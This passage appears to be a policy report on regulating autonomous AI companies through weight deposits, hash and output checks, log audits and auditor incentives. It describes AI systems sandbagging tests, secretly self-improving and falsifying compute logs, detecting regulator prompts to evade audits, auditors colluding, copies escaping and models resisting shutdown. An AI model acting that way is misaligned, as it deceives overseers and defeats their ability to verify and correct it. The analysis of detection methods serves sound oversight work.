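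Deleting records early would protect users further, but it could also destroy evidence. The July agents had started using improvised message boards during training, from May onward, and OpenAI learned how the habit began only by rereading old reasoning. A rule requiring all records to be deleted after 30 days would have erased those from May before anyone knew to look for them. Regulators could instead set different retention periods for different records. Messages between agents and lists of their actions usually contain less about users than the reasoning does, so A-corps could keep them for a year or more and delete users' own text much sooner.

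## Giving regulators copies of the operating weights

A regulator with a copy of an AI's weights can run the AI again and test it, as well as review monitoring records of what it did. American drug makers must similarly keep a sample of each batch until a year after its expiry date, so that someone can test it if patients fall ill. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no copy of the research model behind most of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated.

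### What a copy makes possible

With a copy, a regulator can repeat a test as often as it likes, using questions that neither the AI nor its developer has seen. It can also look for abilities that ordinary testing misses. MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, told the US Department of Commerce that new prompting techniques, added software and further training can bring out abilities nobody predicted. If an AI deliberately does badly on a test, a little training on correct answers may bring out the hidden skill much faster than it would teach a new one.

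A copy also helps settle disputes. Suppose an A-corp's log shows that it refused to help a customer with hacking, while the customer's records show that it agreed. The regulator can give the copy the same request and see which answer it tends to produce.

Someone who holds the weights can read and change the model's activations as it runs. For example, a tester could try to suppress the activations that occur when the model classifies a situation as a likely test, then see whether it behaves worse. A developer could offer this access on its own machines, but the regulator would then depend on the developer's tools.

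The most useful way for a regulator to check compliance with the ban on unsupervised self-improvement is to subtract the weights a human approved from the weights now in use. If every difference is zero, the A-corp is running the approved model. Otherwise, the differences show which parts of the model changed and by how much, but not what effect the change had. Measuring the effect requires testing the model from before and after the change, and a court would need tests of this kind to set the penalty.

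### What a copy leaves out

A model with the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. In 2025 the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X went wrong three times because someone had deployed an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025). Comparing Grok's weights from before and after each incident would not have revealed the changed prompt.

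To rerun a disputed action, a regulator therefore needs several records besides the weights:

- the instructions and the full conversation up to that point;
- any memory files that the AI could read;
- what its tools returned, such as the web pages it opened;
- the sampling settings and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices;
- the software version and the type of chip.

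Even with all of these, the rerun may produce different output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large open model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can change with the other requests the chip is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

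A long task is even harder to repeat. If the copy opens a different web page from the one the original opened, the recorded page is no use, and giving the copy access to the live internet could be dangerous.

Reruns are thus better evidence of a system's general tendencies than of what it did in a particular case. If the copy never agrees to help the hacker in 1,000 attempts, the system's true rate of agreeing is probably below 0.3 percent. But a system that receives a million such requests a month could still agree to as many as 3,000.

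### Making the deposit

The word "operating" in Salib and Goldstein's proposal matters because developers save many versions during training, most of which never do any work. A sensible rule would cover each version that acts in the world and require its deposit before it starts work. Otherwise, an A-corp could upgrade itself, use the upgrade for a week and delete it before depositing a copy. The developer would usually make the deposit, since most A-corps would probably rent their models.

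A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer that in under half an hour, so size is not a major obstacle. The deposit should include the code needed to run the model, because the regulator can't run it from the weights alone.

The registry would record a hash of each version and the time it arrived. Developers often convert a model to a smaller number format to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash, so each format would need its own entry. Someone also has to run the deposited file before sealing it, because an A-corp could deposit the wrong model and the hash proves only that the file has not changed since it arrived. Officials could give the deposited model and the working system the same few hundred prompts and compare the answers.

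After that, the copy can stay encrypted and offline. Opening it should require at least two people and a stated purpose, and an outside body should keep a record of who opened it and what they ran.

The time limit on penalties is a natural guide to when a regulator should delete its copies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs its proceedings against makers of general-purpose models, normally gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A regulator with a similar limit could keep each version for five years after its last use and then destroy the decryption key, which would also make every encrypted backup useless.

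### Checking that the deposited weights are the ones running

An A-corp could deposit one model and run another. The most direct check is attestation, in which the hardware signs a hash of the weights it has loaded and the registry compares it with the hash of the deposited copy. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and software and ties the check to particular chips. The check does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A regulator might accept relying on the chip maker, which is seldom the party under suspicion, but a check limited to particular chips would leave out much of the world's computing power.

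#### Comparing answers

Without special hardware, the regulator can give the same prompts to the deposited copy and the running system and test whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this method, called model equality testing, detected a distortion 77.4 percent of the time in the median case, with about ten answers to each prompt. The review adds that the method can confirm a model's identity only if the tester has reference weights, which is a good argument for a deposit. Without them, a tester can tell only whether the system has changed since the last test.

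Small changes are harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some by training them on as little as a single example. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Model equality testing scored 0.670. Their own method, which uses the log probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, scored 0.915. Hourly checks with their method would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

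At the time, only 23 percent of the reachable services on a large marketplace returned log probabilities, but a law could require A-corps to supply them. More seriously, every method had trouble with fine-tuning through a small adapter, one of the cheapest ways to upgrade a model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without log probabilities. They search for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights changes the answer. They found such prompts easily on most of the 131 services they tried. Their method was about as accurate as those that use log probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that see only text. But a positive result is only a reason to look further, because new chips or software can also change the answers.

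#### Recomputing sampled answers

Karvonen and colleagues use the reference weights more fully, to check each token the model is claimed to have produced. A model scores every candidate for the next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. A verifier with the same weights, input and seed can generate identical noise, so it should pick the same token. When it doesn't, the verifier measures how far the claimed token's noisy score falls below that of the token it picked. Small gaps look like rounding error, but many large ones suggest that a different model produced the output.

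The verifier compares the tokens one at a time, each time taking the A-corp's earlier text as given. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. If each token had an independent 98 percent chance of matching, an honest system would pass a test that required an identical 300-token answer only about 0.2 percent of the time.

From 300 tokens, the method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1 percent. A subtler change, to how the model stores its working memory, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixing chip types made small changes harder to detect, and with one of the three models, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting.

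If the A-corp also saves compressed activations, the verifier needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But matching activations show only that the approved model could have processed the text, and an A-corp could write the text by other means and then run it through that model. The experiments didn't test any set-up altered by further training, so it is uncertain how well either version would detect an AI that had secretly improved itself.

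A regulator that tested 1,000 honest A-corps a month at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag about ten of them. Repeating the test would clear those flagged by chance, but an A-corp with unusual chips might fail every time.

Recomputing everything would take too much computing power, so the regulator has to sample. If an A-corp uses unapproved weights for one job in 100, checking 300 random jobs gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those jobs. The A-corp must not know in advance which jobs the regulator will pick. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking models that run on strangers' computers, meets this requirement by making each computer commit to its results before the system draws the sample. An A-corp could do the same by sending the registry hourly hashes of its answers. Sampling covers only work that the A-corp records, however, so it would miss an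 unapproved model that only plans in secret.

#### Proofs that need no copy

Song's own method would let an outsider check an answer without seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights and settings, and later attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. Such a proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

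Proofs have been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Song's system proves only a random sample of the work, and took about 450 seconds on one chip for a model with 0.6 billion weights. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation departs from the committed model. That suits a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model, but an A-corp that retrained a few layers might escape detection. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

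| | What the regulator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Attestation** | The registered hash and suitable chips | Depends on the chip maker and does not cover every chip |
| **Comparing answers** | The deposited copy and permission to send prompts | Can miss small upgrades, especially through adapters |
| **Recomputing answers** | The deposited copy, the original inputs and the seed | Needs good records; untested on retrained models |
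| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The published commitment | Expensive, and tolerates partial changes |

### Weights that change all the time

These checks assume that a version stays in use for a while, which is mostly true today. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. Services from the provider Fireworks changed at a rate of about 2.2 times a year, and those from Chutes at about 0.8.

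A system that learned from its own work might change every hour, or 720 times in 30 days. For a model with 70 billion weights, full copies of every version would fill about 100 terabytes a month. If the system learned through an adapter 1/500 the size of the model, one full copy and 720 adapters would fill about 340 gigabytes.

When the whole model changes, the A-corp could register a hash of each version, deposit a full copy once a day and keep the versions in between for a month in case the regulator asks for one. Daily copies would miss an upgrade that the AI installed after one deposit and removed before the next. Recomputing answers from that period might still expose the upgrade, because those answers would not match any registered version.

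The regulator could also recompute some of the updates by applying the recorded training data to one version and comparing the result with the next. Because of rounding, the two would match only approximately, so an AI could hide a slight push toward a forbidden skill in each update, and over 720 updates these might add up to a large one. Testing the daily copies for that skill would be a better safeguard than examining single updates.

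Nobody could approve 720 updates a month individually. A human could instead approve the learning method and set a limit, such as a maximum score gain on a fixed set of tests, beyond which the system must stop learning until someone reviews it.

### Who should hold the copy

| | Who holds the weights | What the regulator can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full transfer** | The regulator | Run any test at any time, without the developer knowing | Creates a new target for thieves and a temptation for the state |
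| **Escrow** | An independent holder, under seal | The same, but only after a trigger such as a serious incident | Slow to open, and useless if the wrong file is inside |
| **Testing on site** | The developer | Whatever the access rules allow | The developer may learn the tests or present a doctored version |
| **Fingerprint alone** | The developer | Confirm whether a file produced later is the registered one | The developer can delete the weights and leave nothing to test |

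Escrow has a precedent in elections. Since 2005, North Carolina has required voting machine makers to place their software with an independent agent. Diebold, then a leading maker, withdrew from the state, objecting that it could not supply the code of other companies' software, such as Windows. An A-corp that rents its model would have the same problem, because the weights would belong to another company.

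The regulator should be allowed to open a sealed copy after an event that the A-corp cannot easily prevent or dispute, such as a failed comparison of answers, a missing log or a court order. If the regulator first needed "evidence of dangerous self-improvement", it might have to open the copy to get that evidence.

Every version should have a fingerprint, since making one costs almost nothing. A fingerprint, a duty to keep the file and a separate penalty for losing it would together give regulators much of what escrow does. This would fail if an A-corp or developer preferred the penalty to being found out. Escrow is worth its extra cost for systems that might become too powerful to control, and on-site testing would be enough for routine checks of other systems. Full transfer is hard to justify as a general rule because the wrong people might get hold of the copies.

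### Existing powers and a pending bill

Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when other information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and providers that refuse access face fines (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under the implementing regulation, in force since August 10, 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, this access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and tools to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

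The regulation's approach comes closest to testing on site. It provides for access to the weights but does not create a store of copies. The Commission must specify the means, conditions and deadline in each decision, and ask only for access appropriate to the evaluation. It can appoint outside experts, who must keep what they learn confidential.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This stops the provider, or an AI that can read the provider's logs, from learning what the tests are. It also removes a record that could expose misconduct by the evaluators, so someone independent of both sides should keep a record of the evaluation.

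In the United States, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, developers would have to supply the materials needed for the programme, which may include the weights, code and training data. Nobody could release a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

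Legisletter's *S. 2938* page lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would allow full transfer of the weights but has no rules on how the department must store them, who may run them or when the department must delete them.

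Both measures place the duty on developers rather than on AIs, and neither covers small models that an A-corp might train for itself. Companies may also object that a compelled copy exposes their trade secrets or takes their property.

### Theft

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights and ranked defences in five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it. RAND also warned that strong defences are of little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

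Developers themselves are still well short of level 5, the highest security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most are between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first set of requirements for level 5.

Governments and independent testers are not obviously safer. A hacking tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency spread the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that in 2026 thieves stole an access key from the independent tester METR and used about $600,000 in free credits from a model developer. It also reports that attackers later probed METR's systems for a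 way to reach the most advanced models.

A theft of the weights would be irreversible. As MIRI points out, nobody can recall weights once they are widely available, and removing a model's safety training costs very little.

If thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, storing a second copy under equal security raises the total risk to almost 10 percent. The registry could instead encrypt its copy and divide the key among five holders, any three of whom can open it. If thieves have an independent 5 percent chance of getting each holder's part, their chance of getting at least three is about 0.12 percent. The real risk would be higher, because one flaw in shared software could expose all five parts and someone has to decrypt the weights to run them.

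A deposited copy also has a security advantage over a working one because it rarely needs a network connection. RAND judged that the products then on sale could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and developers have to connect their models to serve customers. A store of deposited copies can stay disconnected, and hardware can limit how fast data leaves it. At one megabit a second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 185 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, partly because they may hamper legitimate work, but that matters less for a store opened only a few times a year.

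The copy might try to escape. Regulators who ran it for tests would need the same precautions as a developer testing a new model, and those precautions failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Misuse by the state

A government that holds a copy of the weights could run the model for surveillance or use it to develop cyberweapons, and the refusals the developer trained into the model would not stop it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the security researcher Justin Cappos, who calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once someone has the weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have the Department of Energy propose options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", and a department that already had the weights could act on that option quickly.

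The law could forbid any use except testing and keep the copies away from the military and the police. These rules would help as long as the government obeyed its courts. Physical limits are more dependable. Testers with only eight chips could examine a model thoroughly but could not run thousands of agents. Moving the weights to a bigger data centre would require the consent of the other key holders, at least one of whom should be outside the government, and perhaps outside the country.

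None of this would stop a state willing to seize the copy by force, though such a state could also seize the developer's servers. Escrow therefore increases the danger most where the developer is abroad, or where the A-corp keeps its own weights and the government would otherwise have trouble finding them.

### How an AI might regard its copy

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI resists its owner because it expects someone to switch it off or retrain it. Giving a regulator a copy of the AI could look like preparation for both. Officials could try thousands of tricks on the copy until one worked, then use that trick on the original. They could also ask the copy the lowest price it would accept for a vaccine, which would leave the AI at a hopeless disadvantage in bargaining. The AI would then have less to gain from trade, and so less reason to remain peaceful.

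Salib and Goldstein also want humans to invest in defences that deter AIs from attacking people, including an off switch that works only some of the time. Testing the switch on a copy of the AI's weights would make it more reliable. The copy could therefore deter an attack or provoke one, depending on whether the AI believes humans will use what they learn only for defence. Escrow with narrow triggers gives the AI more reason to believe this than full transfer does. A ban on using the copy in negotiations, with damages payable to the A-corp, would also help.

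Some AIs might welcome a deposited copy as a backup. In tests by Palisade Research, some models resisted shutdown more when no other copy existed, which weakly suggests that a safely stored copy could make shutdown less threatening. Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

The copy might also have interests, since nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. Even if they do, storing a sealed file is probably not a problem, because nothing is running. Running it starts a new instance, but customers of popular models do this millions of times a day, so a few hundred reruns would hardly change the total. However, regulators would do unusual things to their instances, such as deceiving them, altering their internal states or putting them through the same crisis repeatedly.

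The rules for animal research suggest a workable approach. Many countries require scientists to justify the number of animals they use and to avoid needless suffering, without first determining what the animals feel. An ethics board could similarly ask testers why they need 1,000 runs of a distressing scenario when 100 might be enough. It could also review plans to delete weights. Deleting one of several identical copies loses little, but the sealed copy may be the only one left if the developer has gone out of business.

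## Checking the records against one another

A deposited copy can help a regulator establish that an AI's weights have changed, but it can't show what compute the change took or whether anyone approved it. The regulator needs other records for that, some of which the AI under suspicion wrote.

Suppose an A-corp called Tern answers customers' questions for online shops. It owns its model, which has 70 billion weights, and rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. It secretly spends 36,000 of those chip-hours training the model to plan and negotiate better. Tern leaves this change to the model out of its report to the regulator and labels the 36,000 chip-hours "customer service" in its log. The cloud provider's meter records the true total of 720,000 chip-hours and the power the chips drew. The weights Tern deposited at the start of the month no longer match the ones it runs.

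Tern labelled those hours falsely instead of leaving them out, so its log's total still matches the provider's bill. Other comparisons can expose the lie, though each can miss some false entries.

| Records compared | A lie this would expose | A lie this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Report and log** | A report that contradicts Tern's own entries | The same false story in both |
| **Report and provider's meter** | Too low a figure for rented chips | A false purpose, or chips rented elsewhere |
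| **Report and weights** | "We have not changed the model" | Improvements made through new instructions or tools |
| **Log and provider's meter** | Missing hours and, if the power readings are good enough, training under another label | Forbidden training that looks the same as permitted training |
| **Log and weights** | A log with no training run to explain a changed model | Training that produced a model Tern has not yet used |
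| **Provider's meter and weights** | "We use only these chips", if the model changed while they did no training | A false account of which training job changed the model |

The changed weights contradict both Tern's report and its log, and the power readings may contradict the log as well. Tern could still blame the mismatch in weights on new chips and the power readings on a classifier's mistake. Suppose honest A-corps fail the check on weights 1 percent of the time and the check on power 3 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 3 honest A-corps in 10,000 fail both. But new chips might cause errors in both checks at once, so the regulator should also demand the file Tern is running and compare its hash with the registered hash.

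Tern's customers provide another check. Answering a request takes about two operations per weight for each token. Even at a tenth of the chips' training speed, 36,000 chip-hours could answer about 18 million requests of 2,000 tokens each. The shops would have paid for those requests, and monitoring software would have recorded the conversations. If the requests appear in neither the invoices nor the recordings, the label is almost certainly false.

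Tern could forge invoices, but the shops could deny having received them. The shops and the provider are useful witnesses because they gain nothing from Tern's upgrade. Agreement between the report and the log is much weaker evidence, because Tern wrote both. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a developer that owns its data centres even if it classed its computing as internal, but that developer's meter readings would have the same weakness because it would produce them itself.

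### What random audits can find

A computer can compare totals in seconds, but finding out whether a particular job matches its label may take an auditor some time, so auditors usually check a sample. If a share f of the entries is false, a randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, and n such entries are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one false entry is therefore:

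1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, the chance of drawing at least one false entry is about 95 percent. This chance is about the same whether the log has thirty thousand entries or three million. If Tern logs each chip every 15 minutes, its log for the month has about 2.9 million entries, and 144,000 of them, or 5 percent, are false. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 false entries.

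Auditors also have to recognise the false entries they sample. If 1 percent of a log's entries are false and auditors recognise only one in ten of those, their chance of catching at least one in 300 samples falls from 95 to 26 percent, the same as if 0.1 percent were false and they recognised every one.

Tern could also improve its odds of hiding the secret training by writing one line for each job. If it ran 2,000 jobs in the month and the secret training was one of them, a sample of 300 lines would include it only 15 percent of the time. The regulator can prevent this by drawing random chip-hours instead of random lines. A job that used 5 percent of the compute then has a 5 percent chance of selection at each draw, however Tern records it. Financial auditors similarly sample by the dollar, which makes large invoices more likely to be selected.

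Random sampling does little to catch rare but serious violations. If one entry in a million is false, checking 300 entries gives a 0.03 percent chance of finding a false one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3 million samples, and reaching the 25 percent that deterred the AI in the earlier worked example would take about 288,000. A tax office loses very little money if it misses one false receipt in a million, but one false entry in a compute log could hide that an AI copied its weights to an unregistered machine.

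Comparing totals works better in such cases because it covers every entry at once. The provider's count of data leaving Tern's machines should equal the total of the transfers Tern declared. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Tern's model is 140 gigabytes, so an undeclared copy would create a noticeable difference between the two totals even if it took up only one line of the log. To hide the copy, Tern would have to declare it as customer traffic, and the customers could say how much data they received.

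Auditors can also concentrate on entries near a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in test scores or an hour when the monitoring software was off. Suppose a failed check on the weights narrows the search to 600 entries, one of which is false. Auditors who examine 300 of them have a 50 percent chance of finding it. An AI that learned which signs attract auditors would hide its violations elsewhere, so auditors should still choose some entries at random.

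### Passing the test while breaking the rule

Even a thorough audit can fail if the system behaves differently during it. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

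The laboratories had measured correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

Tern could do the same by using the approved model to answer any prompt that looked like the regulator's and the upgraded model to answer all others. The running system would then seem to match the deposit. The regulator could avoid this by sending its prompts through a shop's account, or by recomputing answers that Tern had already given to customers.

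### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Volkswagen deceived honest testers, but some auditors have a reason to overlook violations. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The written safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

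Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

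- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest auditors.

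Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the factories. Better audits would probably do less where the regulator rarely imposes penalties.

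The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which one mattered most, though Duflo and colleagues found other evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The changes did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

An auditor of AI companies has the same incentive as the factory auditors in Gujarat if it depends on the audited party for its next contract. A registry could charge A-corps a levy, assign their auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. The levy should also cover the full cost of an audit, since an auditor who loses money on honest inspections has a reason to skip them.

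### Government institutes

Governments could audit A-corps themselves, but they would need many more people. If an auditor takes ten minutes to check an entry, a sample of 300 entries takes 50 hours. Checking a sample that size from each of 1,000 A-corps every month would take about 330 full-time auditors.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts the staff of the EU's AI Office at 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts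 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three main Western bodies. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, while others asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Companies risk fines for misleading answers, but the office still needs independent evidence to identify them.

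The American body has far less money and no comparable powers. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more funding.

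Companies voluntarily submit models for testing by the American government under a framework that the White House had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows a plan to raise funding for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

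Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October. But the institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a parliamentary debate in which one speaker called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a legal power to stop dangerous launches. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld what was then its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

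The British institute could probably do much of the technical work in Tern's case, such as testing the model before and after the change, but only if Tern agreed. The AI Office could compel a large developer to cooperate, but it has few people to examine what it gets. Neither has experience auditing thousands of small companies run by AIs, which would be closer to the work of a tax authority.

### Licensed private auditors

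Hadfield doubts that hiring more civil servants would be enough, because most knowledge of how advanced models work is inside the companies that build them. A government can buy a car, crash it into a wall, and use well-established physics to predict how other cars will fare. Scientists have no comparable way to predict how a large model will behave, and outside researchers can't afford to build one to study.

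Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private firms to work out what companies must do to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one of these firms as its regulator. The firms would compete for customers and invest in better methods, but would lose their licences if those methods did not achieve the government's outcomes.

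The weak point is that the companies choose which firm oversees them. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence and could lose it, yet they competed by offering cheap and favourable reports. Hadfield's government would supervise the firms more actively, but that is difficult when violations are rare and grave. A lax firm's clients might go for years without a visible disaster, so its results would look as good as a strict firm's. Assigning the firms at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but it would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

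Lawmakers could let an A-corp choose the firm that designs its safety procedures but have the registry assign another firm to audit its records. The auditor would then depend on the registry for work, while the designers could still compete on price and quality. The registry would have to forbid the two firms from sharing owners.

### AI auditors

AI auditors could compare all 2.9 million entries in Tern's log with invoices within a day, so they would not need to sample. Lies would still be difficult to recognise.

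If one auditor misses 20 percent of false entries and a second, independent auditor also misses 20 percent, together they miss only 4 percent. Two copies of the same model may miss the same entries, in which case the second adds nothing. Models from different developers are a better choice, although they are trained on much of the same text and probably miss some of the same entries. The Hugging Face investigators risked this kind of overlap when they relied on a model that had also run some of the agents.

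An auditor might also share the audited AI's interests. If it runs on the same model as Tern and treats Tern's success as its own, it has a reason to keep quiet about the secret training. Auditors with different goals could still become lenient with one another if they expected to audit each other later. The registry can make this harder by assigning auditors at random from a large pool, hiding the names of the companies they audit and giving them no private channel to those companies. Hiding Tern's name would not help if the auditor could recognise its own model's style in the records.

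Regulators should therefore measure how well their auditors perform. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly plant 100 false entries in the copy of a log that it gives to an AI auditor. The copy would have to omit the hashes that link the entries, because the planted entries would break the chain and the auditor could then identify them. An auditor that reports 80 of the 100 planted entries probably misses about a fifth of similar false entries. But a disloyal auditor might report the planted entries and ignore Tern's false ones, so the planted entries should closely resemble real violations.

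Paying an AI auditor for each violation it reports would encourage false accusations. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by rewarding auditors whose reports agreed with an independent check. An AI auditor could similarly lose money both for accusing an honest A-corp and for missing a dishonest one.

Many of the checks on Tern need no AI. A short program can add up chip-hours and compare hashes, and engineers can inspect every line of it beforehand. Regulators could reserve AI auditors for questions that need judgement, such as whether a job's stated purpose is plausible, and have people repeat a random fifth of that work without warning.

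## Legal limits on compelled disclosure, inspection and copying

The checks on Tern work only if the law can make Tern, its cloud provider and its customers hand over their records. The US Constitution limits that power through its rules on compelled speech, searches, self-incrimination and the taking of property. Judges developed those rules for people and for companies run by people, so it is clearest how they apply to developers. How they would apply to an A-corp, or to an AI with rights of its own, is partly guesswork.

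If the law recognised an AI in its own right, the AI's ability to resist compelled disclosure, inspection and copying would depend largely on what kind of legal person it became. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which exist only because the law creates them, from natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about their nature. Under international law and the laws of most countries, recognition as a natural person, which they call "legal identity", automatically gives access to basic rights, including due process and freedom of conscience and speech. An AI with legal identity could therefore resist far more than one recognised as a fictional person, which would probably be in much the same position as an A-corp.

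| | Developer | A-corp | AI with legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speech** | Must usually report facts about its own business, but can often refuse to give opinions | Probably the same or weaker protection | Probably a person's full protection |
| **Searches** | Must produce relevant records, usually with a chance to object first | The same, though registration could make inspection a condition | Could object to copying and constant monitoring |
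| **Self-incrimination** | No privilege | No privilege, though its human owner has one | Could refuse answers that expose it to criminal punishment |
| **Property** | Can claim payment if the state publishes its trade secrets | Can claim only for secrets it owns | Unclear whether its weights are property at all |

### Compelled speech

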